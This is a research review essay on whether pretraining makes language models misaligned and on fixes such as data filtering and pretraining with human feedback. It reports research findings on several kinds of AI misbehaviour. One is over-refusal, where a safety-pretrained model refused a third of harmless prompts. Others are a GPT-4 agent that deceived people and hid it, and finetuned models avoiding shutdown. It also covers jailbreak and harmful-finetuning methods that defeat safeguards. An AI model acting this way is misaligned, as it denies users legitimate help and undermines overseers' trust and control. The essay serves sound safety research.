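# The claim of Anwar et al. that pretraining produces misaligned models

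## What Anwar et al. argue, and what they mean by a misaligned model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict how documents, many of them from the web, continue. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it does not yet act as an assistant. In post-training, developers then use examples and rewards to teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Most research on making models safe has concerned post-training. In 2024, Usman Anwar of the University of Cambridge and colleagues argued that this approach often fell short, and that researchers should look at pretraining too.

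Anwar, Saparov and colleagues make this argument in a few pages of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long research agenda that sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. The agenda first circulated in April 2024 and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Seven of the problems concern the scientific understanding of language models, six concern how companies develop and deploy them, and five concern society and governance. The argument is in Section 3.1, "Pretraining Produces Misaligned Models", the first of the six on development and deployment. Much of the evidence for it is in Section 3.2, which covers the weaknesses of post-training (Anwar et al. call its safety part "safety finetuning").

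### From imitation to misalignment

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its parameters, written θ, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

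Here x is a document of T tokens drawn from the training text p, and each term inside the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is high when the model gave those tokens low probabilities. The product of the probabilities is the probability of the whole document, so a low loss means a high likelihood for the training text, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the best possible base model by this measure matches the distribution of its training text exactly.

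The formula treats good and bad text alike. Suppose three in ten passages that open with a certain phrase go on to an insult. The loss is lowest when the model gives the insult a probability of three in ten, and a model that never produced it would have a higher loss. In section 3.1, Anwar et al. argue from this property as follows.

1. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating its training text, and treats all of that text as equally good.
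2. Web text contains a great deal that developers do not want, and a larger dataset brings in more of it.
3. The base model therefore shows stereotyped biases, invents facts, leaks private information and explains how to do illegal and harmful things.
4. Post-training reduces these faults but often fails to produce a robustly safe and aligned model.
5. Researchers should therefore look for ways to change pretraining itself, so that the base model is safer and better aligned from the start.

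For step 2, Anwar and colleagues cite work by Abeba Birhane and write that harmful content grows in proportion to the dataset. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2023) compared two collections of captioned web images, LAION-400M and LAION-2B, and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one, so hateful content grew faster than the dataset. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, 2023) found the same rise, and also more racial bias in models trained on the larger collection. Both audits concern image captions, however, and their results may not hold for text datasets that are collected and cleaned differently.

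### The 2024 evidence that post-training is shallow

The argument depends most on step 4, because if post-training reliably removed what pretraining put in, nobody would need to change pretraining. Anwar et al. support this step with three findings. First, several research groups had shown that a small amount of further training on adversarial examples undoes safety finetuning in models including Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4. Second, other groups had found jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out content a model has learned to refuse. Some worked just by putting the request into base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits) or into a language with little training data. Third, bias came back in settings that developers had not tested. ChatGPT showed few stereotypes in simple evaluations, but when Wan and colleagues had models write reference letters, the letters showed gender bias.

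The findings on further training and jailbreaks concern people who set out to defeat the safeguards. The reference letters are better evidence that post-training had left the model's habits in place, because they involve an ordinary user making an ordinary request.

One proposed explanation was that post-training only adds a thin wrapper around abilities learned earlier. Lin and colleagues compared base models with their finetuned versions and found that finetuning changed the probabilities of only a small fraction of tokens, mostly in safety disclaimers and conversational style. The difference was largest early in a text and faded as the context grew. Large pretrained models also resist forgetting. When one seems to have lost a skill, special prompting or a little training on the old task brings it back. But Clymer and colleagues had already found cases in which finetuning added new capabilities,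 which are hard to explain if post-training is only a wrapper, and much of the work on why models resist forgetting used vision models or fairly small language models.

The inference from here to step 5 is weaker than it looks. In section 3.2, Anwar et al. treat the same failures as a reason to build better finetuning methods, including training that supervises a model's reasoning as well as its answers, and techniques for making a model unlearn specific knowledge. Shallow post-training is a reason to try something else, and changing pretraining is one option. A cleaner base model also might not withstand the attack by further training, because the attacker supplies the harmful examples.

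### What the authors ask for

The agenda calls for five lines of work on pretraining, with eight research questions, numbered 69 to 76.

| Line of work | Main obstacle in 2024 | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and editing the training text | Rules and narrow classifiers miss harm that depends on context, and filtering has side effects of its own | 69: How can detection improve, perhaps with feedback from human labellers? 70: Could a language model rewrite harmful text, or could added synthetic text offset it? |
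| Auditing datasets | Existing tools look for copies of a given passage, not for passages with a similar meaning | 71: Can such tools find harmful text of various kinds? 72: Can auditors use the way a model learns different examples to sort the data? |
| Attributing outputs to training data | Methods scale poorly and often miss relevant documents | 73: How can attribution scale up, and how can its results improve the dataset? |
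| Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) | Tests covered only a few qualities, such as toxicity and code style | 74: Can feedback go beyond "good" and "bad", for instance to separate scores for harmlessness and helpfulness? |
| Changes that help later safety work | Researchers had explored few of them | 75: Can pretraining make models easier to interpret? 76: Can it make them resist learning specific harmful tasks? |

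PHF labels each piece of pretraining text by how acceptable it is, so that the model can learn from bad text without producing it later. Anwar et al. cite a study of PHF whose first author, Tomasz Korbak, also co-wrote the agenda.

Anwar et al. do not expect filtering to solve everything. Genocide and slavery are facts of history, and a developer cannot simply drop them from the training text. Editing the text also has limits. A developer can add more female doctors and male nurses, but cannot change history to include as many queens as kings.

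Attribution matters most for finding where a fault comes from. In principle, it could trace a biased or deceptive answer to particular documents and so show whether pretraining or post-training caused it. In 2024 it could not yet do this well. It was unclear how to apply the methods efficiently to a model whose training stages use different objectives, and no theoretically grounded version existed for reinforcement learning, the reward-based training used in much post-training.

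### Whether "misaligned" is the right word

Anwar et al. call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends, and they take that actor to be the developer. An aligned system may still fail because it lacks ability. They reserve "safe" for a system that is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. Elsewhere in the agenda, they distinguish a capability failure, where the model cannot do the task, from an intent-alignment failure, where it has not understood or adopted what the human wants.

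This definition is awkward to apply to a base model. If the developer wants a helpful assistant, then every base model is misaligned, because it continues text rather than helping the user. Even a model trained only on an encyclopedia free of harmful text might well respond to a plea for advice with another encyclopedia entry. If the developer wants only faithful imitation, then a model that follows one racist post with another is behaving as intended. On either reading, harmful text is not the chief cause of misalignment, contrary to section 3.1.

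The examples in step 3 fit "unsafe" better than "misaligned". Advice on committing a crime is knowledge that a prompt can draw out. A leaked address may have been harmless where it first appeared, and the harm comes from repeating it. Bias comes closest to misalignment because it can affect how a model treats people even in tasks unrelated to stereotypes, as it did in the reference letters.

Invention fits the argument worst, because it need not come from bad text at all. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They then proved that pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training text is true. The proof compares producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can double as a judge: it accepts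 a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold. The two error rates then obey

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, and err with the subscript "judge" is how often the judge goes wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of possible errors. For birthdays it is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. So where the judge can only guess, as with a birthday that the training text never gives, the model must often be wrong.

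As a rough rule, then, the rate of invention for facts with no pattern behind them is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had reached a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and concluded that good predictors may need post-training to curb this kind of invention.

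False text does add errors of its own, and Kalai and colleagues list it as a separate cause. But the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) warns that a model that has seen too few false or misleading examples can be worse at telling fact from fiction, so deleting false text may also do harm. The bound applies only to models whose probabilities stay close to the frequencies in the text. Post-training can move a model away from those frequencies and teach it to say that it does not know, although most benchmarks still reward guessing. The remedy for this fault is therefore largely post-training. Of the changes to pretraining in section 3.1, the promising one is letting models look things up in documents, which does not involve removing harmful text.

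### Content and dispositions

The heading of section 3.1 covers two claims that need different evidence. The first, about content, is that pretraining on web text gives a model knowledge, phrases and associations that its developer does not want it to produce. A researcher can test this by prompting the model and reading what it writes. The second, about dispositions, is that pretraining gives a model tendencies, such as to deceive, seek power or avoid being switched off, that appear when nothing in the prompt asks for them. To test this, a researcher has to put the model in a situation where it could behave well or badly, and then find out which stage of training caused its behavior.

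The remedies may also differ. Filters for hateful or dangerous text remove text based on its content, and most would let through a novel about a scheming machine. Yet if models can learn dispositions from text at all, they could plausibly learn them from such a novel.

The 2024 agenda supports the claim about content, but on dispositions Anwar and colleagues mostly ask questions. In their section on agents, which are models that plan and act with some independence, they report that an agent built on GPT-4 deceived people and then covered it up, even after being told that its conduct was illegal. They also cite Perez and colleagues, who found that models finetuned with reinforcement learning showed a stronger tendency to avoid shutdown. If anything, that result points to post-training as the source. In Question 50, Anwar and colleagues ask whether such behaviour comes from pretraining or finetuning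 data.

Anwar et al. come closest to the stronger claim when they discuss interactions between agents. Post-training includes little of this kind of interaction, so they expect agents to rely on what they learned in pretraining, and they note that language models share many cognitive biases with the people who wrote the training text. But they present this as a reason for research, and in question 54 they ask what role pretraining data plays in agents' dispositions. They had also chosen to focus on problems that were imminent and relatively undisputed, and in 2024 the idea that a model might learn its goals from its training text met neither criterion.

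## Removing harmful text from the training data

The simplest response to section 3.1 is to delete the harmful text before training starts. A model cannot repeat text it was never trained on, and supporters of deletion argue that missing knowledge is much harder to restore than knowledge that post-training has only suppressed. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues had already raised doubts about suppression in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They found that further training on selected text made models less toxic when generating without a prompt, but that prompts could still draw out toxic text. They asked whether what a model had learned in pretraining could ever be fully removed.

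This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and block answers. Once the parameters are public, users can remove these safeguards and train the model further on whatever they like.

### How filters work

The fastest filters use lists of words and websites. They can process billions of pages, but they cannot distinguish a page that promotes violence from one that reports it. A trained classifier does better. It is a small model that learns from labelled examples to score each document, and the developer deletes every document whose score passes a threshold. A large language model can also classify documents using a written definition of harm. Running it on a whole training set takes too much compute, so developers often have it label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels.

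These methods usually keep or delete whole documents, whereas token-level filters pick out words and phrases inside a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, illustrate the need for token-level filters with GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from occasional snippets in its English training documents. Deleting every document that contained French would have also removed a great deal of English.

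A developer who lowers a filter's threshold to catch more harmful text will also delete more clean text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety classifier labeled 27.6 billion of 500 billion pretraining tokens as harmful. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a filter catches 95% of this harmful text and wrongly removes 5% of the clean text. It would catch 26.2 billion harmful tokens, miss about 1.4 billion, and discard about 23.6 billion clean tokens, so nearly half of the deleted text would be clean. That share rises when harmful text is rarer. If only 0.5 billion of the tokens were harmful, the same filter would discard more than 50 clean tokens for every harmful one it caught.

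### Experiments on dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, designed a two-stage filter to limit this waste while keeping a model ignorant of biology that someone could misuse. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Candidate training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set, and a classifier checks the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. Preferring to delete too much rather than too little, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier for the main part of pretraining and removed every document with two or more terms. They used the classifier only in one version of midtraining, the last part of base-model training, which uses more carefully selected data.

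They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered text, and gave them multiple-choice questions about the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common sense.

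O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but not the filtering.

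But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the 10,000-step attack would cost less than $100 in computer time. They also trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those of viruses. Filtering worked better in larger models, but even for the largest, about $80 of further training restored the abilities that filtering had removed. Both figures are for an attacker who already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that data to be the real obstacle, and note that the dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects best against people who could rent the computers but could not assemble the data.

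An attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, so a model that can search the web may be able to retrieve what filtering removed. Someone with a search engine could also find the passage without the model. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the passage, but no defence withstood further training combined with a helpful passage.

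Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect at Anthropic when they filtered out text about weapons of mass destruction, as they report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on questions about the subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, and harmless abilities showed no significant drop. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge, leaving that to later work.

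Chen and colleagues' comparison of filters is more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model given written rules, classified the test documents most accurately. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed harmful text and false alarms. A much smaller trained classifier scored 0.94. Yet when Chen and colleagues combined the two in a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A good score on labelled examples is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work.

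Rathi and Radford tested token-level filtering on medicine, a harmless stand-in, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. One version kept medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and a stricter version replaced them with a placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford deleted whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filter had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did only slightly worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

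Token-level filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random and found that even a small rise in errors made the filter much weaker. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can make up for a poor classifier by deleting more tokens, but this somewhat impairs the model's learning of everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

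### Objections to filtering

The main obstacle to filtering in 2024 was the difficulty of judging harm that depends on context, and classifiers have become better at this. Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, so it can distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. But no classifier can separate good uses from bad when the same facts serve both, as in much of biology. For such subjects, Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users. The developer could make the full model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, rather than starting from scratch.

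Filters can also be unfair to marginalised groups. Older studies that Anwar et al. cite found that filters removed text by and about these groups. O'Brien and colleagues still list cultural bias among the weaknesses of filtering, citing work from 2021 and 2025. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, report that developers of modern training sets still use a toxicity classifier from 2019. A filter for a technical subject seems less likely to have this fault, since it targets a topic rather than a way of speaking. But the recent experiments judged filters mainly by what the models knew afterwards, which would not show whose writing the filters had removed.

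Some toxic text may even be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus a share of text from 4chan that ranged from 0% to 25%. 4chan is a forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussions. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, up to a share of 20%, but it also made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards, with the best results at around 10%. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests, where lower is better.

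| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Finetuning on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples mixes toxicity with other concepts, so steering against it also disturbs unrelated concepts, and that more examples give the model a cleaner concept of toxicity. Their figures support this. Weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity more than strong steering of the clean model, and did less damage to its general ability to predict text. However, the gain from ordinary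 finetuning on example answers was under two points.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the benefit is limited to propensities that don't require precise knowledge, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Technical facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that has never seen them cannot easily work them out. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits a further experiment by Rathi and Radford, who trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had read placeholders instead of medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained without whole medical documents did badly, refusing other questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the placeholder model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic text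 uses familiar words in a toxic way. So the case for deletion is strong for technical knowledge and weak for toxicity. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing text about AI systems that scheme or deceive might also make models less inclined to do either, but they did not test this.

The remaining objection, from Ball and Hackemann (2026) in *Position*, is that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, since a method that can remove knowledge of weapons can also remove knowledge of a massacre. They cite press reports that Chinese AI companies filter their training text for politically sensitive keywords, and that the Communist Party's newspaper has been creating a dataset of approved text. Even without their developers intending it, Western models have given censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has so much influence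 over the text available in that script.

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They also consider pretraining filters harder to misuse than later controls, because only someone with great resources and access to the whole training process can apply one. But censorship through pretraining filters would be harder for users to undo, because they can sometimes persuade a model to drop a refusal but cannot prompt it to recall an event that was missing from its training data. More openness would help outsiders tell a safety filter from a political one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that several leading developers say they filter their pretraining text, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how much.

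### Rewriting instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues tried to keep the information in harmful text without its harmful form. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite text scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm. In one case, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. They also used these dialogues as material for essays on the ethics of such requests. Finally, they scattered a warning marker through harmful passages and had the finished model avoid continuations likely to lead to it.

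Maini and colleagues tested each step on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, all the models received the same kind of safety training, and nearly all attacks then failed. Differences between the models appeared once the researchers trained them further on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety.

| Pretraining text | Attacks that succeeded after the mathematics training |
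|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus essays on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning markers | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest text made the results worse, which matches what Li and colleagues found for toxicity. The markers brought the largest single improvement, but they had to be present from the start. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only in finetuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

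Some of this safety may come from refusing too much. In a later comparison, Minder and colleagues found that the model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the models they had trained themselves. When they gave Maini and colleagues' base model their own post-training, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. Maini and colleagues had not seen this problem in their own test on 300 harmless requests, so its size depends on which prompts the testers choose. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several versions of the model. They found that filtering did not consistently make it more resistant to harmful finetuning, and that a prompt full of examples could get past its safeguards.

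Rewriting can also backfire when the aim is to remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write false versions of the biology documents and added them to the filtered training text, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. Adding the false documents did not clearly work better than filtering alone, and it often raised the trained model's score on the dangerous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

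### Finding the text that does the harm

A developer can delete or rewrite only the harmful text that it finds. Maini and colleagues propose that every new dataset come with a safety report card showing how its documents are spread across the harm scores and how often phrases from a list of harmful topics occur per million tokens. The scores can capture harmful meaning in unfamiliar words, an advance on the auditing tools of 2024, but the phrase counts still depend on exact wording.

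Attribution, which traces a model's behavior back to its training text, could also guide a filter. Influence functions, one family of attribution methods, estimate how a model's output would change if a given training example had counted for more or less. A classifier targets text about a dangerous subject, but that is not always the text that teaches the model a dangerous skill, which a filter based on attribution could target. Rathi and Radford warn that some highly influential passages may get past a classifier. They chose to filter tokens partly because Grosse and colleagues had found that influence varies widely within a single document. Chen and colleagues in 2025 and Rathi and Radford in 2026 still described filtering by influence as a direction for future research.

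Modular pretraining keeps the risky text in the training data but directs what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters, which the developer can remove before release. Maiwald and colleagues credit the approach to Cloud, Shilov, Roland and their co-authors. They see an advantage over filtering because it can produce two models, one with the risky knowledge for trusted users and one without. It might also cope better with poor labels, because the model could learn to store knowledge from unlabelled risky text in the same parameters. This partly answers question 76 of the 2024 agenda, on whether pretraining can make a model resist learning harmful tasks. But an attacker with the right text could still try to teach the model the removed knowledge.

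## Keeping harmful text but labelling it: pretraining with human feedback

Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) keeps harmful text but scores each piece of it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to filtering in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They argued that deleting all undesirable text reduces a model's abilities too much, and that less varied training text can make it less robust and more biased. For example, an abusive forum post may still contain good grammar and a correct explanation of how an engine works.

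### Five ways to use a score

Korbak and colleagues split each document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in computer code. A function R scores each segment, and higher is better. For offensive language, R is minus the probability of toxicity that the classifier Detoxify assigns, so a harmless sentence scores close to 0 and an abusive one close to −1. Ordinary pretraining maximises the document's log-probability, and the five PHF methods change that objective in different ways.

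Filtering keeps a document only if the average score of its segments is above a threshold t:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_\theta(x) & \text{if } \operatorname{avg} R(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Conditional training keeps everything. It puts a marker c before each segment, "good" if the segment's score is at least t and "bad" if it is lower, and the model learns to predict the marked-up document in the usual way:

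$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

Here n is the number of segments. To get acceptable text from the finished model, a developer begins its input with a "good" marker and blocks the model from producing a "bad" marker.

Unlikelihood training uses no markers. It raises the probability of segments that score above the threshold and lowers the probability of each token in the others:

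$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlike}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t} \; \sum_{j} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\right)$$

The number α sets how hard training pushes against bad text, and j counts the tokens in a segment.

The remaining two methods give better segments more weight. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-probability of each segment by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls as the score drops. Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but first subtracts the model's estimate of the score from the actual score.

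Suppose a document has three sentences that score −0.02, −0.90 and −0.05, and the threshold is −0.1. Conditional training marks them good, bad and good, and the model learns from all three. Filtering discards the whole document, including the two harmless sentences, because the average score is −0.32. Unlikelihood training teaches the model to make every word of the middle sentence less likely, including the ordinary ones. Reward-weighted regression, with the β of 1 that Korbak and colleagues used for toxicity, gives the sentences weights of 0.98, 0.41 and 0.95. Toxicity scores can't fall below −1, so even the worst possible sentence keeps a weight of 0.37, which may help explain why this method did poorly.

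Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, interprets conditional training as an application of Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

In the earlier example, a phrase leads to an insult three times in ten. If the markers are accurate, insults follow only "bad" markers, so a model that perfectly matches the marked text gives them no probability after a "good" one. If the scorer instead misses one insult in ten but never marks a harmless passage as bad, the probability of an insult after a "good" marker is 0.03 divided by 0.73, or about 4%. Better training cannot remove this remainder, because it comes from errors in the labels.

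The model also learns what kind of text follows a "bad" marker, so anyone with an open-weight model can use that marker to prompt it for harmful text. Labelling therefore cannot replace filtering when the aim is to keep dangerous technical knowledge out of the model.

### The 2023 experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate tasks were to avoid offensive language, to avoid revealing personal data such as email addresses, and to write code that follows Python's style guide. The researchers then had each model write 4,096 passages and scored them with the same tools that had scored the training text.

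The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. On all three tasks, no other method beat conditional training on both good behaviour and general ability. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability mainly by how closely a model's predictions matched those of the much larger GPT-3. Filtering also did well, and was best on code style, but it reduced general ability the most on two of the tasks. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for personal data or code style. The two weighted methods improved behaviour only slightly and noticeably reduced general ability.

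Conditional training largely preserved the models' abilities in ordinary language. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the model trained to avoid toxicity averaged 71.4 and the one trained to avoid personal data averaged 72.5, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model. Differences this small could be due to chance. But on a test of writing working programs, the PHF models did clearly worse than the ordinary one. Only filtering closed the gap, and only on one of two measures.

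Korbak and colleagues tested the models under attack by having another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts to draw out bad behaviour. It did this for ten rounds, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. The most effective prompt against each model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. But scores were still rising after ten rounds for every training method, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done better.

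Despite the method's name, software rather than people scored the training text. Detoxify scored it for toxicity, a second program detected personal data by matching patterns and recognising names, and a third checked style. The same tools graded the results, so an insult that Detoxify overlooks would have counted as acceptable in both training and testing.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a similar idea on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They put a plain sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before about a third of the training samples. When the same kind of sentence also preceded the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 61% lower than with ordinary pretraining. Without the sentence in the prompt, the reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points smaller. Filtering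 lowered the chance by only 17%, even though the researchers had replaced the deleted samples with clean ones. The models trained on labelled text also became slightly better at recognising offensive text, an ability that filtering can weaken. Here too, one classifier both labelled the training text and graded the output, although the researchers cite evidence that its scores closely track human ratings.

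### Earlier feedback or more feedback

Korbak and colleagues also claimed that feedback works better from the start of pretraining than at the end. To test this, they trained models normally for the first 50% or 90% of pretraining and used feedback only for the rest. The table gives the results for personal data, where a lower score is better.

| Feedback began | Tokens with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
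| At the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Halfway through | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | About 300 million | 0.0023 |

When reporting the last result, the paper gives the late budget as 3.3 billion tokens. This is a misprint, since that would be the whole training set, and the description of the setup gives about 300 million. The model with feedback from the start also resisted attacks better. Ten rounds of adversarial prompts raised its score to the level that a model with late feedback reached after one.

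Korbak and colleagues concluded that it is better to teach a model good behaviour from the start than to let it learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models that received feedback earlier also received more of it. The model in the first row received twice as much as the second and eleven times as much as the third. They also write that alignment is closely tied to the *quantity* of feedback, which fits the table just as well.

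Models that began conditional training late had also never seen the markers before, and both their behaviour and their general ability got worse for about the first 100 million tokens, a third of the smaller budget. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining but left it out because its results were not competitive with the other methods'. Reinforcement learning was already a widely used way to align models, so without it the experiment mostly compares early labelling with late labelling, and provides little evidence about how PHF compares with the best post-training.

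The comparison favoured late feedback in one respect, because it gave finetuning a larger share of the training budget than developers usually do. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers usually devote far less than a tenth of the budget to finetuning, and cite examples between 0.1% and 1.6%. A developer who can easily score a whole pretraining dataset may therefore do well to use feedback throughout, even if its timing makes no difference.

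A fairer test would give two models the same amount of feedback at different times. Korbak and colleagues trained such a pair to avoid toxicity, one with feedback in the first half of training and the other with feedback in the second half, but they put the result in an appendix and did not discuss it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started adding safety data, including the warning markers of Maini and colleagues, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. The best starting point depended on the method used to select the finished model's words, but a later start again meant less safety data. Separating the effects of timing and quantity requires holding the number of training tokens equal, and other researchers have since run such an experiment.

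Google's PaLM 2, a much larger model that Anil and colleagues described in 2023, complicates the claim that feedback must run throughout pretraining. Its developers labelled only a fraction of the pretraining documents for toxicity, and toxicity still fell sharply. But a small fraction of a very large dataset can contain more labelled text than Korbak and colleagues' entire training set, so the amount of labelled text may still be what matters. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training dataset, points out that Google gave too little detail to reproduce the method, so outsiders cannot check.

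### From two markers to written critiques

Question 74 of the 2024 agenda was whether feedback could go beyond "good" and "bad". In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two richer forms of feedback at NVIDIA. They had a language model rate each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, and combined the ratings into one of five labels from "low" to "high". The same model also wrote a one- or two-sentence critique of each document. Cui and colleagues put either the label or the critique before the document as ordinary text. A developer using the finished model starts the prompt with a "high" label or a description of the kind of text wanted.

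When Cui and colleagues trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, the labels raised its average on eight tests from 43.1 to 48.7, with the largest gains in mathematics and programming. When they further trained a partly trained model, ordinary training needed up to 2.8 times as much computing power as training with labels to reach the same score, even counting the computing power used to write the labels. Critiques did better still, averaging 55.7 in one comparison where labels averaged 53.1.

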